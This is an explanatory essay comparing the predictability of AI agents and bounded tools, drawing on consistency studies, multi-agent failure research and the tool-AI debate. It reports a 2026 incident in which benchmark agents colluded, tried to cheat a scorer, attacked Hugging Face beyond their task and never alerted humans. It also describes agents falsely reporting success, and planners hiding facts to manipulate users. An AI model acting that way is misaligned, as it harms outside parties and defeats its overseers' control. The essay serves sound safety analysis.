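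The models mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87. The arguments they passed to those tools were less alike, at 0.69. For example, two flight searches with the same city and day, but one for arrivals by noon and the other by eleven, share two of four distinct values and score 0.5. The final written answers matched exactly in fewer than 5 per cent of comparisons.

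Vague requests made the arguments much less consistent. The similarity between arguments was 0.52 on vague tasks, such as "Get me ready for the investor call", compared with 0.72 on clearly specified ones. The choice of model had a smaller effect, which Yagubyan takes as a reason to clarify instructions before switching models. However, only four of the tasks were vague.

He also found that when runs differed, the first difference came in the first two steps 60 per cent of the time, and he recommends monitoring those steps. But even his hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average, so there were few later steps where runs could first differ. The figure may not hold for an agent that works for hours.

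Agents were correct 90.2 per cent of the time in the half of model-task combinations where the order of tool calls was more consistent, and 61.2 per cent of the time in the other half. Variation in the arguments passed to tools was not significantly related to correctness, and Yagubyan calls it benign. However, his scoring checked only certain key arguments, so an agent that emails the right person a slightly wrong fare could still pass.

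Consistency may also go with correctness simply because easy tasks produce both. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined this in 8,000 agent runs. On easy tasks, consistent behaviour went with more correct answers for three of the four models. On hard tasks, the relation reversed. Of 61 pairs of a model and a hard task in which the model behaved consistently, 52 produced wrong answers. These cases resemble agent A's night trains, and a monitor that looked only for unusual runs would miss them.

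### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele and colleagues asked whether AI systems fail by making the same mistake repeatedly or by making different ones. They split error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the system's average behaviour lies from the target, and variance is how much individual runs scatter around that average. Error incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

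$$\text{error incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

For the booking agents, a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the target is 1. Agent B averages 0.8 on every trip, so its squared bias is $(1 - 0.8)^2 = 0.04$ and its variance is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. Its total error is 0.2, so its error incoherence is $0.16/0.2 = 0.8$. Agent A has no variance on any trip. All its error is bias on the two night trains, so its error incoherence is 0.

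On pass-or-fail tasks like these, error incoherence is the chance that, after a randomly chosen failure, a new run of the same task succeeds. Retrying is usually worthwhile with agent B but pointless with agent A.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, so these models are now old. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, where an agent fixes software bugs. The researchers normally took at least 30 samples per question. For the coding tasks, they recorded which of the software's tests each attempt passed. For multiple choice, they used a related measure based on the probabilities of the answers, and varied both the worked examples in the prompt and the random draw.

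Across all the tasks and frontier models measured, the longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. The relation with model size was less clear. As Qwen3 models grew, this share fell on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose noisily.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The team interprets this as a sign that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

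Averaging several answers reduced variance roughly in proportion to the number averaged and left bias unchanged. This works for multiple-choice questions, but not for actions such as buying a ticket, because purchases can't be averaged.

The paper predicts from these results that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will tend to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, knowing an agent's goal will do little to help predict its failures.

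### Objections to the study

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) objects mainly to the word "incoherence", which the original version used without "error" in front of it. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't pursue a goal effectively. The measure doesn't capture this. A system with tiny errors that are nearly all random counts as highly incoherent, and a broken program that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent.

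The booking agents show the same problem. An agent with the same success rate on every trip has an error incoherence equal to that success rate. If agent B's success rate rose from 80 to 95 per cent, its error incoherence would rise from 0.8 to 0.95, though it would fail only a quarter as often. So error incoherence can rise with model size even as performance improves. This doesn't explain the result about longer runs, because lower success rates on harder tasks would by themselves reduce error incoherence.

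RobertM also thought the paper had overstated the link between model size and incoherence. He thought its small models had high bias in the imitation experiment because they lacked ability, not because they had the wrong goal. He added that a system that deceived its testers might behave well while they measured it and make only a few random-looking errors. Another commenter pointed out that varying behaviour is sometimes the best strategy, as in games where an opponent can exploit a predictable player.

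One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments with some of these points and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. The revised paper uses the term "error incoherence". In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent and warn that systems may still coherently pursue badly chosen goals that people trained into them. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, defended the basic question by arguing that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but not to change how it divides into bias and variance, so better systems could still fail in either way.

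A commenter who partly defended the paper argued that varied errors are some evidence against a stable wrong goal, because a capable system with such a goal should usually choose the same wrong action. The commenter thought this evidence was extremely weak for much more capable systems. That seems about right, particularly since the tasks all had clear targets and gave the models little opportunity to reveal a hidden goal.

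Task difficulty could also explain why errors vary more when models reason for longer, because models reason for longer on harder questions. Hägele and colleagues tried to control for this by comparing attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at the median reasoning length and found clearly higher error incoherence in the longer half, although accuracy was similar in both.

This comparison removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes the variation. For some questions, a short argument may lead to only one or two answers and a long argument to many. The longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it. An experiment that deliberately changed the amount of reasoning would be better evidence. In the closest one in the paper, error incoherence fell slightly, rather than rising, when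 models had a larger reasoning budget, except for Sonnet 4.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main result but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes. If so, two agents with the same error incoherence might need different fixes.

### What a fair comparison with a tool would need

None of these studies compares an agent with a bounded tool on the same job, so they don't show how much less predictable agents are. Since a route planner only returns a list, a fair test would compare the agent's completed trips with those of travellers who use the planner and book the trips themselves. The travellers would vary too, because they might choose different flights on different days or miss a cancellation notice.

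Both sides would need the same trips, including some with a cancellation halfway through, and the same underlying model if the tool uses one. The experimenters could first replay recorded fares, to isolate the variation that comes from the system and its user, and then repeat the test with live fares. They would need many runs of each trip, because with only five, agent B would look perfectly reliable on a third of its trips. They would also have to check the bookings themselves, because agents sometimes report success when they have failed.

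The choice of trips could decide the result, because a test of simple return flights would favour the planner, while one full of strikes and cancellations might favour the agent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge, and recommends measuring the whole course of a run as well as its result.

Part of a tool's advantage may come from the person who checks its output before acting on it. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with a 90 per cent success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. The experimenters could therefore include a version of the agent that asks the traveller before each payment. If that version did as well as the planner, the lack of a human check would explain more of the difference than the agent's ability to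 plan and adapt.

They would also need to record how long each system reasons. In the study by Hägele and colleagues, error incoherence rose with the length of reasoning even on multiple-choice questions, where the model gives an answer and stops. A tool that reasons at length before recommending a route may therefore vary more from run to run than an agent that makes two quick searches and buys a ticket.

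## What changes when several agents work together

Suppose five agents handle a trip in sequence. One interprets the traveller's request, the next chooses a flight, the third chooses a hotel, the fourth pays and the fifth enters the trip in her calendar. Each does its own part correctly 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and none of them checks what it receives. The chance that the whole trip is right is

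$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

A company can also use extra agents by giving them all the same job and taking the majority answer. Agent B, which books any trip correctly with probability 0.8, gains from this. If three copies run independently, at least two are right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 \approx 0.90$$

Three copies of agent A all fail on the same night-train trips, so their majority vote is right 80 per cent of the time, no more often than a single copy.

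How agents are connected determines whether adding more makes the result easier or harder to predict. On Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency, one agent with a 90 per cent success rate scores 0.64, but a chain of five such agents scores 0.03, which means its outcome is almost as unpredictable as a coin toss. One copy of agent B scores 0.36, while a vote among three copies scores 0.63.

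Agreement between agents is also hard to interpret. All three copies of agent B are right 51.2 per cent of the time and all wrong 0.8 per cent of the time, so when they agree, they are right at least 98 per cent of the time. Copies of agent A always agree, but they are right only 80 per cent of the time. A traveller who sees three matching answers can't tell whether they came from copies of A or B. Real agents probably fall between the two, because copies of one model share its training and probably some of its mistakes. Voting also lowers accuracy on hard tasks. If each copy is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right only about 35 per cent of the time.

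### Errors passed on as facts

The first agent in the chain may be unable to tell whether "7/10" means 7 October or 10 July. If it guesses July and passes on only "outbound 10 July", the next agent receives a plain date with no sign that it was a guess. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes this as the basic hazard of multi-agent systems, where one agent's output becomes another's input and an unchecked error can pass through the whole chain.

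*From Spark to Fire* (2026) measured the spread by planting an error in the instructions of the first agent and recording the share of agents that had adopted it after each message. In chains, the share rose in steps as the error moved from one agent to the next. Where an agent hears from several colleagues, repeated exposure makes adoption more likely. In a simplified form of the paper's model, each of $k$ colleagues who have adopted the error convinces an agent with probability $q$, so the agent adopts it with probability

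$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

With $q = 0.3$, one colleague convinces the agent 30 per cent of the time, and three convince it 66 per cent of the time. But the three may all have taken the error from the same source, and then their agreement is no stronger evidence than one message. The researchers planted the error themselves, so the experiment shows how errors spread but not how often they arise.

Discussion between agents can correct an error, but it can also remove the only correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised one another's answers until a correct minority view disappeared. In another case, the later agents in a sequence committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had supplied any substantive evidence. These are single cases, but the first shows why a vote may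 be less reliable after a discussion than before it, since discussion can make the agents' errors depend on one another.

### Feedback and incentives

Two agents can also fail together when neither makes a mistake. Suppose one has booked a flight for Monday, the other has booked a hotel for Tuesday, and each is instructed to match the other's date. If both check at the same moment, the flight agent moves to Tuesday and the hotel agent moves to Monday. The dates still differ, so both move again, and they may continue until a fare sells out. In a test where the other booking stays fixed, either agent would correct the mismatch in one step. *The Ineliminable Anchor* refers to older work on accidents of this type, in which every component works as designed, and concludes that checking components can't replace checking the whole system.

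*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts such failures by the agents' incentives. Miscoordination occurs when agents want the same thing but fail to act together, like the two booking agents. Conflict occurs when agents' aims differ and they harm one another's interests. For example, two travellers' agents might each reserve several seats to keep the other from getting the last one, and leave both travellers paying more. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate against the wishes of the people affected, as when several hotels' agents jointly keep prices high. A remedy for one kind of failure can worsen another. A shared message channel would help the two booking agents agree on a date, but would also make it easier for the hotels' agents to fix prices.

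When agents work for different principals, people may disagree about what counts as a failure. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the same act can be faithful to one principal and a failure for another. For example, a hotel's agent that keeps quiet about tomorrow's discount serves the hotel but costs the traveller money.

### What failed runs show

Most later work uses the catalogue of multi-agent failures from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025). For an early version, described in *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), expert annotators examined 150 tasks on five software frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. The later dataset contains 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks, labelled by a language model. The failures fall into three groups: poor system design, such as an agent ignoring its role; misalignment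 between agents, such as a breakdown in communication; and inadequate checking of the result.

Cemri and colleagues found that giving agents clearer roles and changing how the orchestrator managed them were not enough. They also predicted, in a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, that better base models would not remove all the failures, because even an organisation of capable individuals can fail if its structure is flawed. Models have improved a great deal since they made this prediction.

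The catalogue shows how teams fail, but not whether they fail more often than single agents. Some of its entries, such as repeating a step or losing the conversation history, can also affect an agent working alone. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analysed only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same kinds of exchange lead to a right one.

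It is also hard to tell which agent caused a failure. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), faulty runs often finish without an error signal, and language models that judged the same outputs under the same definitions sometimes disagreed about what had gone wrong. If the traveller's hotel is booked for the wrong month, the fault might lie with the agent that guessed the date, the agent that booked without asking, or the engineer who left out a check.

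Responsibility becomes even less clear when the agents belong to different organisations. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations agree on common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. The deploying organisation can apply fewer of the available controls in each successive situation, and some failures become impossible for any single organisation to address.

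### Comparing teams with single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of multi-agent system, which the failure catalogues do not do. The researchers, mostly from Google, gave single agents and multi-agent systems the same prompts, tools and overall computing budget. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark.

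In the "independent" structure, agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs. In the "centralised" structure, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work. "Decentralised" agents debated as peers, and the "hybrid" structure combined an orchestrator with messages between peers. The table gives each team's change in success rate relative to a single agent.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best reported team | Worst reported team |
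|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

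The average effect of using a team was −0.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 37.5, so the average barely helps predict any one case. Kim and colleagues attribute the spread to whether a task divides into parts. For a financial question, one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third examines operations. To make an object in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the object. The team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that every agent could already see, and used much of its fixed budget on messages.

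The independent structure's final step only joined the agents' outputs, without comparing them or taking a majority, so its poor results are not evidence against voting.

In the study, independent agents "amplified" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents generated, rather than the increase in wrong answers. On whole tasks, Kim and colleagues put a team's failure rate at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. Once they accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success.

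Teams of agents made fewer errors of some kinds but introduced coordination failures, in which agents misread messages or disagreed about who was doing what. Single agents left out information they had already established in roughly 16 to 25 per cent of cases, and an orchestrator cut this to 8.3 per cent. Coordination failures affected 1.8 per cent of cases in centralised teams and 12.4 per cent in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules for communication.

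Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents tend to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but it deserves some caution. The term for diminishing returns from extra agents did not pass their strictest test, although the unsurprising result that teams do better where single agents do better did. The command-line tasks also fit the rule poorly, because single agents succeeded well below 45 per cent of the time and centralised teams did much worse than they did.

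Mixing different models might help a team avoid shared mistakes, but it can also lower the team's performance. In a small test of 13 mixed teams on web browsing, centralised teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model. Peer teams gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member. A weaker model may add more errors than its different training removes.

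Most usefully for predicting behaviour, a statistical model picked the best structure for 87 per cent of held-out combinations, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the model explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in success rates, and did not forecast them well on an unfamiliar benchmark. A company might therefore know how to organise its agents without knowing how often they will succeed. The study also compares average success, not variation between runs, so the structure with the highest average success could still be less consistent than another.

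The 2026 revision added the software and command-line tasks to the original four benchmarks. One earlier finding, that coordination overhead grows with the number of tools, was no longer statistically significant in the wider and stricter analysis. The revision is useful, but it does not replace an independent replication because the same team carried it out.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

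In all these experiments, researchers decided which agents could talk to one another. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to work alone, but they formed a team. The fullest account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). To investigate, METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to work at OpenAI for six days.

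OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel on ExploitGym, a benchmark of software-hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into one target through one specified flaw. The agents didn't know at first that many tasks were impossible. The benchmark's developers estimate that between 30 and 40 per cent of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way.

Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat the automated scorer, and some noticed traces of other agents in a shared software repository. One left a message there asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

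The agents soon divided the work. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments. Other agents passed on parts of these assignments. Agents agreed on signals for holding or vetoing an action, and began signing messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of success, because the results would help the rest. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

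The group also had plenty of miscoordination. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to wait. One announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, though, the larger failure was collusion, because the agents cooperated well enough to do something that OpenAI had not wanted any of them to do.

The agents also shared the belief, based on the published description of ExploitGym, that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained by the wrong route. They worked out within hours how to produce the right answers, but spent days trying to get around this check. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never implemented it, and that the agents could simply have submitted their answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face as part of this effort, because they hoped to find information there about how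 the scorer worked.

More than a thousand agents were no better than one at catching this mistake. About 95 per cent of those involved ran on the same model, and they had drawn their conclusion from the same document. The group did correct other errors. When one agent predicted a wave of system resets that never came, others quickly rejected its theory. This may be because agents could watch for resets, but each agent shut down when it submitted its work, before the scorer ran.

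It also became unclear who was responsible. Agents often noted that the attack was outside their assigned task, but this rarely stopped them. METR found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some agents posted their concerns on the message board and treated it as an authority. This restrained one agent, which asked the others whether it could email a researcher for access to data and complied when another vetoed the idea as social engineering.

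METR's investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered some of the agents in the attack, to read most of the about 1,300 very long transcripts. They warn that the model may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was.

### Could tests of one agent have predicted it?

Tests of single agents could probably have revealed several of the behaviours involved. A researcher could give an agent an impossible task to see whether it tries to cheat, or show it a made-up message board to see whether it joins in. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) states that the behaviour of interacting agents can't be predicted from the properties of individuals, but this goes further than the evidence. The flight and hotel agents' two rules are enough to predict that they will keep swapping dates, provided someone considers what happens when both act at once.

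The sheer number of agents makes prediction from single tests much harder. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one agent in 10,000 would think of starting a message board. A hundred separate tests would have about a 1 per cent chance of catching one that does. Among 20,000 agents running together, the chance that at least one starts a board is

$$1 - 0.9999^{20{,}000} \approx 0.86$$

and the others only have to find it. Behaviour that is very rare in one agent can thus become likely, and then common, in a large group.

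Small differences between agents can also have large effects. In sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model of crowds, each member joins in once a certain number of others, called its threshold, have done so. If 100 agents have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first joins unprompted, which brings in the second, and eventually all 100 take part. If the second agent's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first joins. Someone who tested the agents individually would find the two groups almost identical.

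The July records fit this model only loosely. Participation rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent of the agents then established on the board after one of them showed that an attack could work. Many may have joined because of that demonstration rather than because others were taking part. But at least one agent noted that the attack was out of scope and still gave "peers doing it" as one of its reasons to continue.

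Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the episode "an absolutely wild incident" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. According to METR, though, OpenAI has said that its agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 4 July, agents' heavy use of the repository caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and replaced the repository with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. It approved new experiments on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were using the new copy to communicate.

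## Whether a bounded tool can stay bounded

OpenAI's agents could turn a software repository into a message board because they had permission to write to it. A route planner that only displays a list can't do anything similar. Karnofsky argued in 2012 that advanced AI would be much safer if it worked like the planner, and that people should expect it to work that way by default.

### The case for tools

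The main attraction of a tool is that a person sees a proposed action before it happens. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that finds two plans for preventing human suffering: killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, whereas a tool would list both, so its user could reject the plan to kill everyone.

In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky added that a tool has no reason to trick anyone. Google Maps displays the best-scoring route because it is programmed to, and it has no score that would rise if it misled the driver. He also suspected, without being highly confident, that intelligence consists of listing possible actions and scoring them, which a program can do without carrying any of them out.

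Some people had told Karnofsky that a system able to improve itself would have to be an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a new tool. If a tool needed more data, it could report which data and why, and people could let it collect some kinds by itself once they had checked enough of its requests. He accepted that programmers racing for power might build agents anyway. He thought this called for security measures to stop them, because they would be unlikely to slow down for a theory of safe goals.

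### Choosing what to show

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, objected that "show the user a plan" sounds simple in English but isn't simple to build. A planner can't examine every plan, so its shortcuts help determine which plans the user sees. It must also describe those plans to the user. Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for the move was a search through an enormous number of positions. Any explanation short enough to read would omit almost all of that search, so something has to select what to include.

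Karnofsky answered in the comments with a more detailed proposal. The program would calculate a plan, print it with a fixed routine and answer questions about the plan's effects, but would contain no code for carrying it out. People would inspect each plan, adjust the program and repeat the process, automating more only after a long run of good results.

Yudkowsky replied that people who ask about a plan's effects want to know about the effects they care about. He gives the example of two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, only one of which saves her music collection. If the planner has no information that people value music, it may describe the two plans identically. It can't list every effect, because every action has far too many. To pick out the effects that matter, it needs much of the knowledge of human values that a safe agent would need.

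Karnofsky granted that such problems were not trivial, but thought that ordinary software developers had often solved them. He couldn't follow Google Maps' internal calculations, for example, yet its map helped him understand its conclusions.

Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was too simple an example to generalize from. He pointed to the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and finding out why it made a particular recommendation would have been much harder. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways to find out. The exchange ended there, without showing much about planners more capable than people.

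The grandmother example doesn't assume that the tool prefers any outcome. A program with no preferences at all can fail to mention the music because nobody put music on its list of effects to report. Deliberate manipulation does require something like a preference, though a fairly ordinary design choice can introduce one. Suppose the planner's best route gets the traveller to Lisbon on time with probability 0.95, and the route she would choose herself does so with probability 0.8. If the planner shows that its route leaves at 4 a.m., she accepts it half the time. If it hides the departure time until she has agreed, she accepts nine times in ten. Her chances of arriving on time are

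$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.875 \quad \text{(time shown)}$$

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.935 \quad \text{(time hidden)}$$

A program that chooses its wording to maximise a traveller's chance of arriving on time will hide the departure time from her, even though nobody told it to deceive her. This doesn't happen with a program that calculates 0.95 and 0.8 and prints both in a fixed format, because it never uses the probability that she will accept a recommendation.

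Karnofsky's fixed routine would therefore prevent this kind of manipulation, but language models don't explain plans this way. They can discuss a plan in ordinary language, which is more helpful than the display he described, but the same trained model produces both the plan and the explanation. If developers train that model on whether users like its answers, the probability that users will accept a plan affects how the model words its explanation.

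### When the best plan is an agent

Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, pointed out that a tool is itself an unusually effective resource for its owner. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. A less explicit plan could have this result as a side effect, or could arrange for people to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it recommends.

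The argument works even for a booking. Suppose airlines cancel 5 per cent of flights, and the traveller notices in time to rebook in half of these cases. If she buys the ticket herself, she arrives on time with probability

$$0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.975$$

If she instead gives the program her bank card and lets it watch for cancellations, and it rebooks successfully nine times in ten, the probability is

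$$0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.995$$

An honest planner that includes both options will rank the second one higher, even if it has no preference about what happens to itself, because that ranking is correct. The traveller can still say no, in which case the planner remains a tool. Armstrong adds that a tool might conceal this part of its plan, "depending on how we've programmed the tool AI's preferences". Only this addition assumes that the tool prefers certain outcomes.

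A commenter replied that people could tell a tool to do a finite task and stop, so creating an agent with a lasting goal would disobey the instruction. The counterargument was that "suggest a plan and stop" limits only the tool, which can obey by suggesting a plan for an agent and then stopping. Developers could exclude plans in which the tool runs itself, but they would also have to catch disguised versions, such as a short script that checks the airline's website every minute and buys a ticket when a flight disappears.

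The indirect version, in which people follow the tool's advice, seems weaker. If the traveller ignores a recommendation, an ordinary planner will show the same list next time, whereas an agent trying to get her to Lisbon might change its wording until she agrees. People can depend heavily on a tool without it becoming an agent in this sense, although their dependence causes other problems.

### Speed and learning

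The essayist Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that people would abandon tools even if tools were safer. Part of the argument is about speed. If a person accounts for a share $h$ of the time that each decision takes, then making the machine faster can never speed up the whole process by more than a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h}$$

If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program, speeding up everything else can at most double the program's speed. Someone who uses a program to book one trip a month won't mind the delay, but a trading firm that keeps the overseer will lose to one that doesn't.

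The person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly selected from the programs' suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as faster, because a system that chooses its own data and computations can learn more from the same resources. For instance, a medical trial whose results are analyzed as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. In what he calls a trivial proof, Gwern adds that an agent can always answer without acting, so the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool.

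As with the blocked bank card, the reasoning is that adding options can't make the best one worse. Gwern acknowledges that an agent would need enough data to learn when to hold back. The proof also concerns only the best possible performance, so it doesn't show that any actual agent will do as well as an actual tool or be as easy to predict.

Much of the learning argument also applies to tools, because Gwern uses "action" broadly enough to include a neural network's choice of which parts of an input to concentrate on. A route planner can choose which roads to examine first and still only display a list. Karnofsky was also willing to let a tool use a fixed set of safe data queries. Agents still have an advantage where a system has to learn by trying things in the world, such as by running its own experiments.

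Customers, companies and armies want results, and they will choose systems that deliver them. The essay's main arguments therefore don't require tools to want anything, despite its title.

### Separate services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. He also thought that people could guide and monitor AI research from outside its fastest loops without slowing it down.

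Drexler's alternative, comprehensive AI services, is a large collection of systems that each perform particular tasks, including developing new services. Together they could do anything a general agent could. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and progress in AI wouldn't depend on a single system that improved itself.

For the Lisbon trip, one service could list flights, another could estimate the chance that each is cancelled, and a third could write the comparison. None of them would need the traveller's bank card. Drexler argues that engineers can bound such services by restricting the information and resources each one receives, even if nobody understands how it works inside. A service with a narrow task can still have broad knowledge, as a translation system may need to know a lot about the world to translate well.

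He also distinguishes good advice from advice that people will accept, as in the example of the 4 a.m. departure. A service can estimate what would happen if someone took each option, without trying to influence the choice. But he warns that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons.

Drexler acknowledges that services would reduce the problem of controlling agents without solving it, and that they could make dangerous agents easier to build. He also thinks researchers need to study how a collection of services might begin to behave like an agent.

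He argued that collusion between highly capable question-answering systems would be fragile and easy to disrupt, but that optimism now looks less secure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to work separately, but they colluded. They were agents with write access, not question-answering systems, so the case doesn't refute him, but it shows how much his argument depends on actually keeping the services apart.

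Orchestrators that give tasks to specialised subordinates look somewhat like Drexler's services. But when the subordinates are copies of one general model with different instructions, only the instructions make them specialists. A flight-search subordinate that also has a browser and saved card details could still buy a hotel room.

### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a different design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and answer questions, but have no goals in the world. One part generates theories that could explain the data. The other answers questions by combining the theories according to how probable they are:

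$$P(y \mid D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(y \mid T)$$

Here $D$ is the data, $T$ a theory and $y$ a possible answer. Suppose the data give a 30 per cent chance that airline staff will strike. A strike would cancel the traveller's flight with probability 0.9, and otherwise the probability is 0.05. The answer to "Will the airline cancel the flight?" is then

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.305$$

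A system that kept only its favourite theory would answer 0.05.

Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using such a system as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and other software blocks the action if the probability is above a set limit. For example, if the limit is 1 per cent and a theory with a 2 per cent probability implies that a booking site is fraudulent, the software blocks the payment. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the idea.

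The design would prevent some of the manipulation that worried Yudkowsky, because training would reward accurate answers and not their effects on people. Someone would still have to define "harm". Accurate answers can also be harmful, because a prediction can help bring about what it predicts. For example, a forecast that an airline will fail can make passengers cancel their bookings.

Prediction can also include imitation. Gwern thought the danger of agents arising inside tools was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, could imitate an agent. Bengio and his colleagues try to avoid this by having their Scientist AI explain why people wrote what they did, instead of continuing the text as those people would. Even if that works, anyone with access could repeatedly ask the system which action would best serve some goal and carry out each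 answer. The whole arrangement would then be an agent, even though the Scientist AI itself would still have no goals.

### A small measured case

Tzanis and Klontzas (*System 1 agents*, 2026) tested a much more modest bound. They built medical research agents that choose from menus and never write text. One model scores the available software functions and picks one. An ordinary program called a compiler then turns each of that function's arguments into a multiple-choice question. The options come mainly from the user's request, the function's documentation, or fixed rules such as unit conversions. The model gives each option a probability. If the request lacks a required value, the agent asks the user for it.

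If the travel agent worked this way and the traveller asked for "2 seats to Lisbon on 13 October", the agent might have to choose the number of passengers from 2, 13 and "not specified". It could wrongly choose 13, but it couldn't make up a number such as 4.

Six versions of the system handled 2,126 requests involving 157 functions. Their 10,888 calls contained no invented argument values. The design guarantees this result, and the test counted as legitimate any option the compiler offered. The results for ordinary agents are more informative. Nine language models working as such agents, each with reasoning switched on and off, put invented values into between 5.5 and 19.7 per cent of their calls.

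| Measure | Best menu-based agent | Best language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests completely right | 93.9% | 91.3% |
| Stated values filled in correctly | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| Calls with an invented value | 0% | at least 7.4% |

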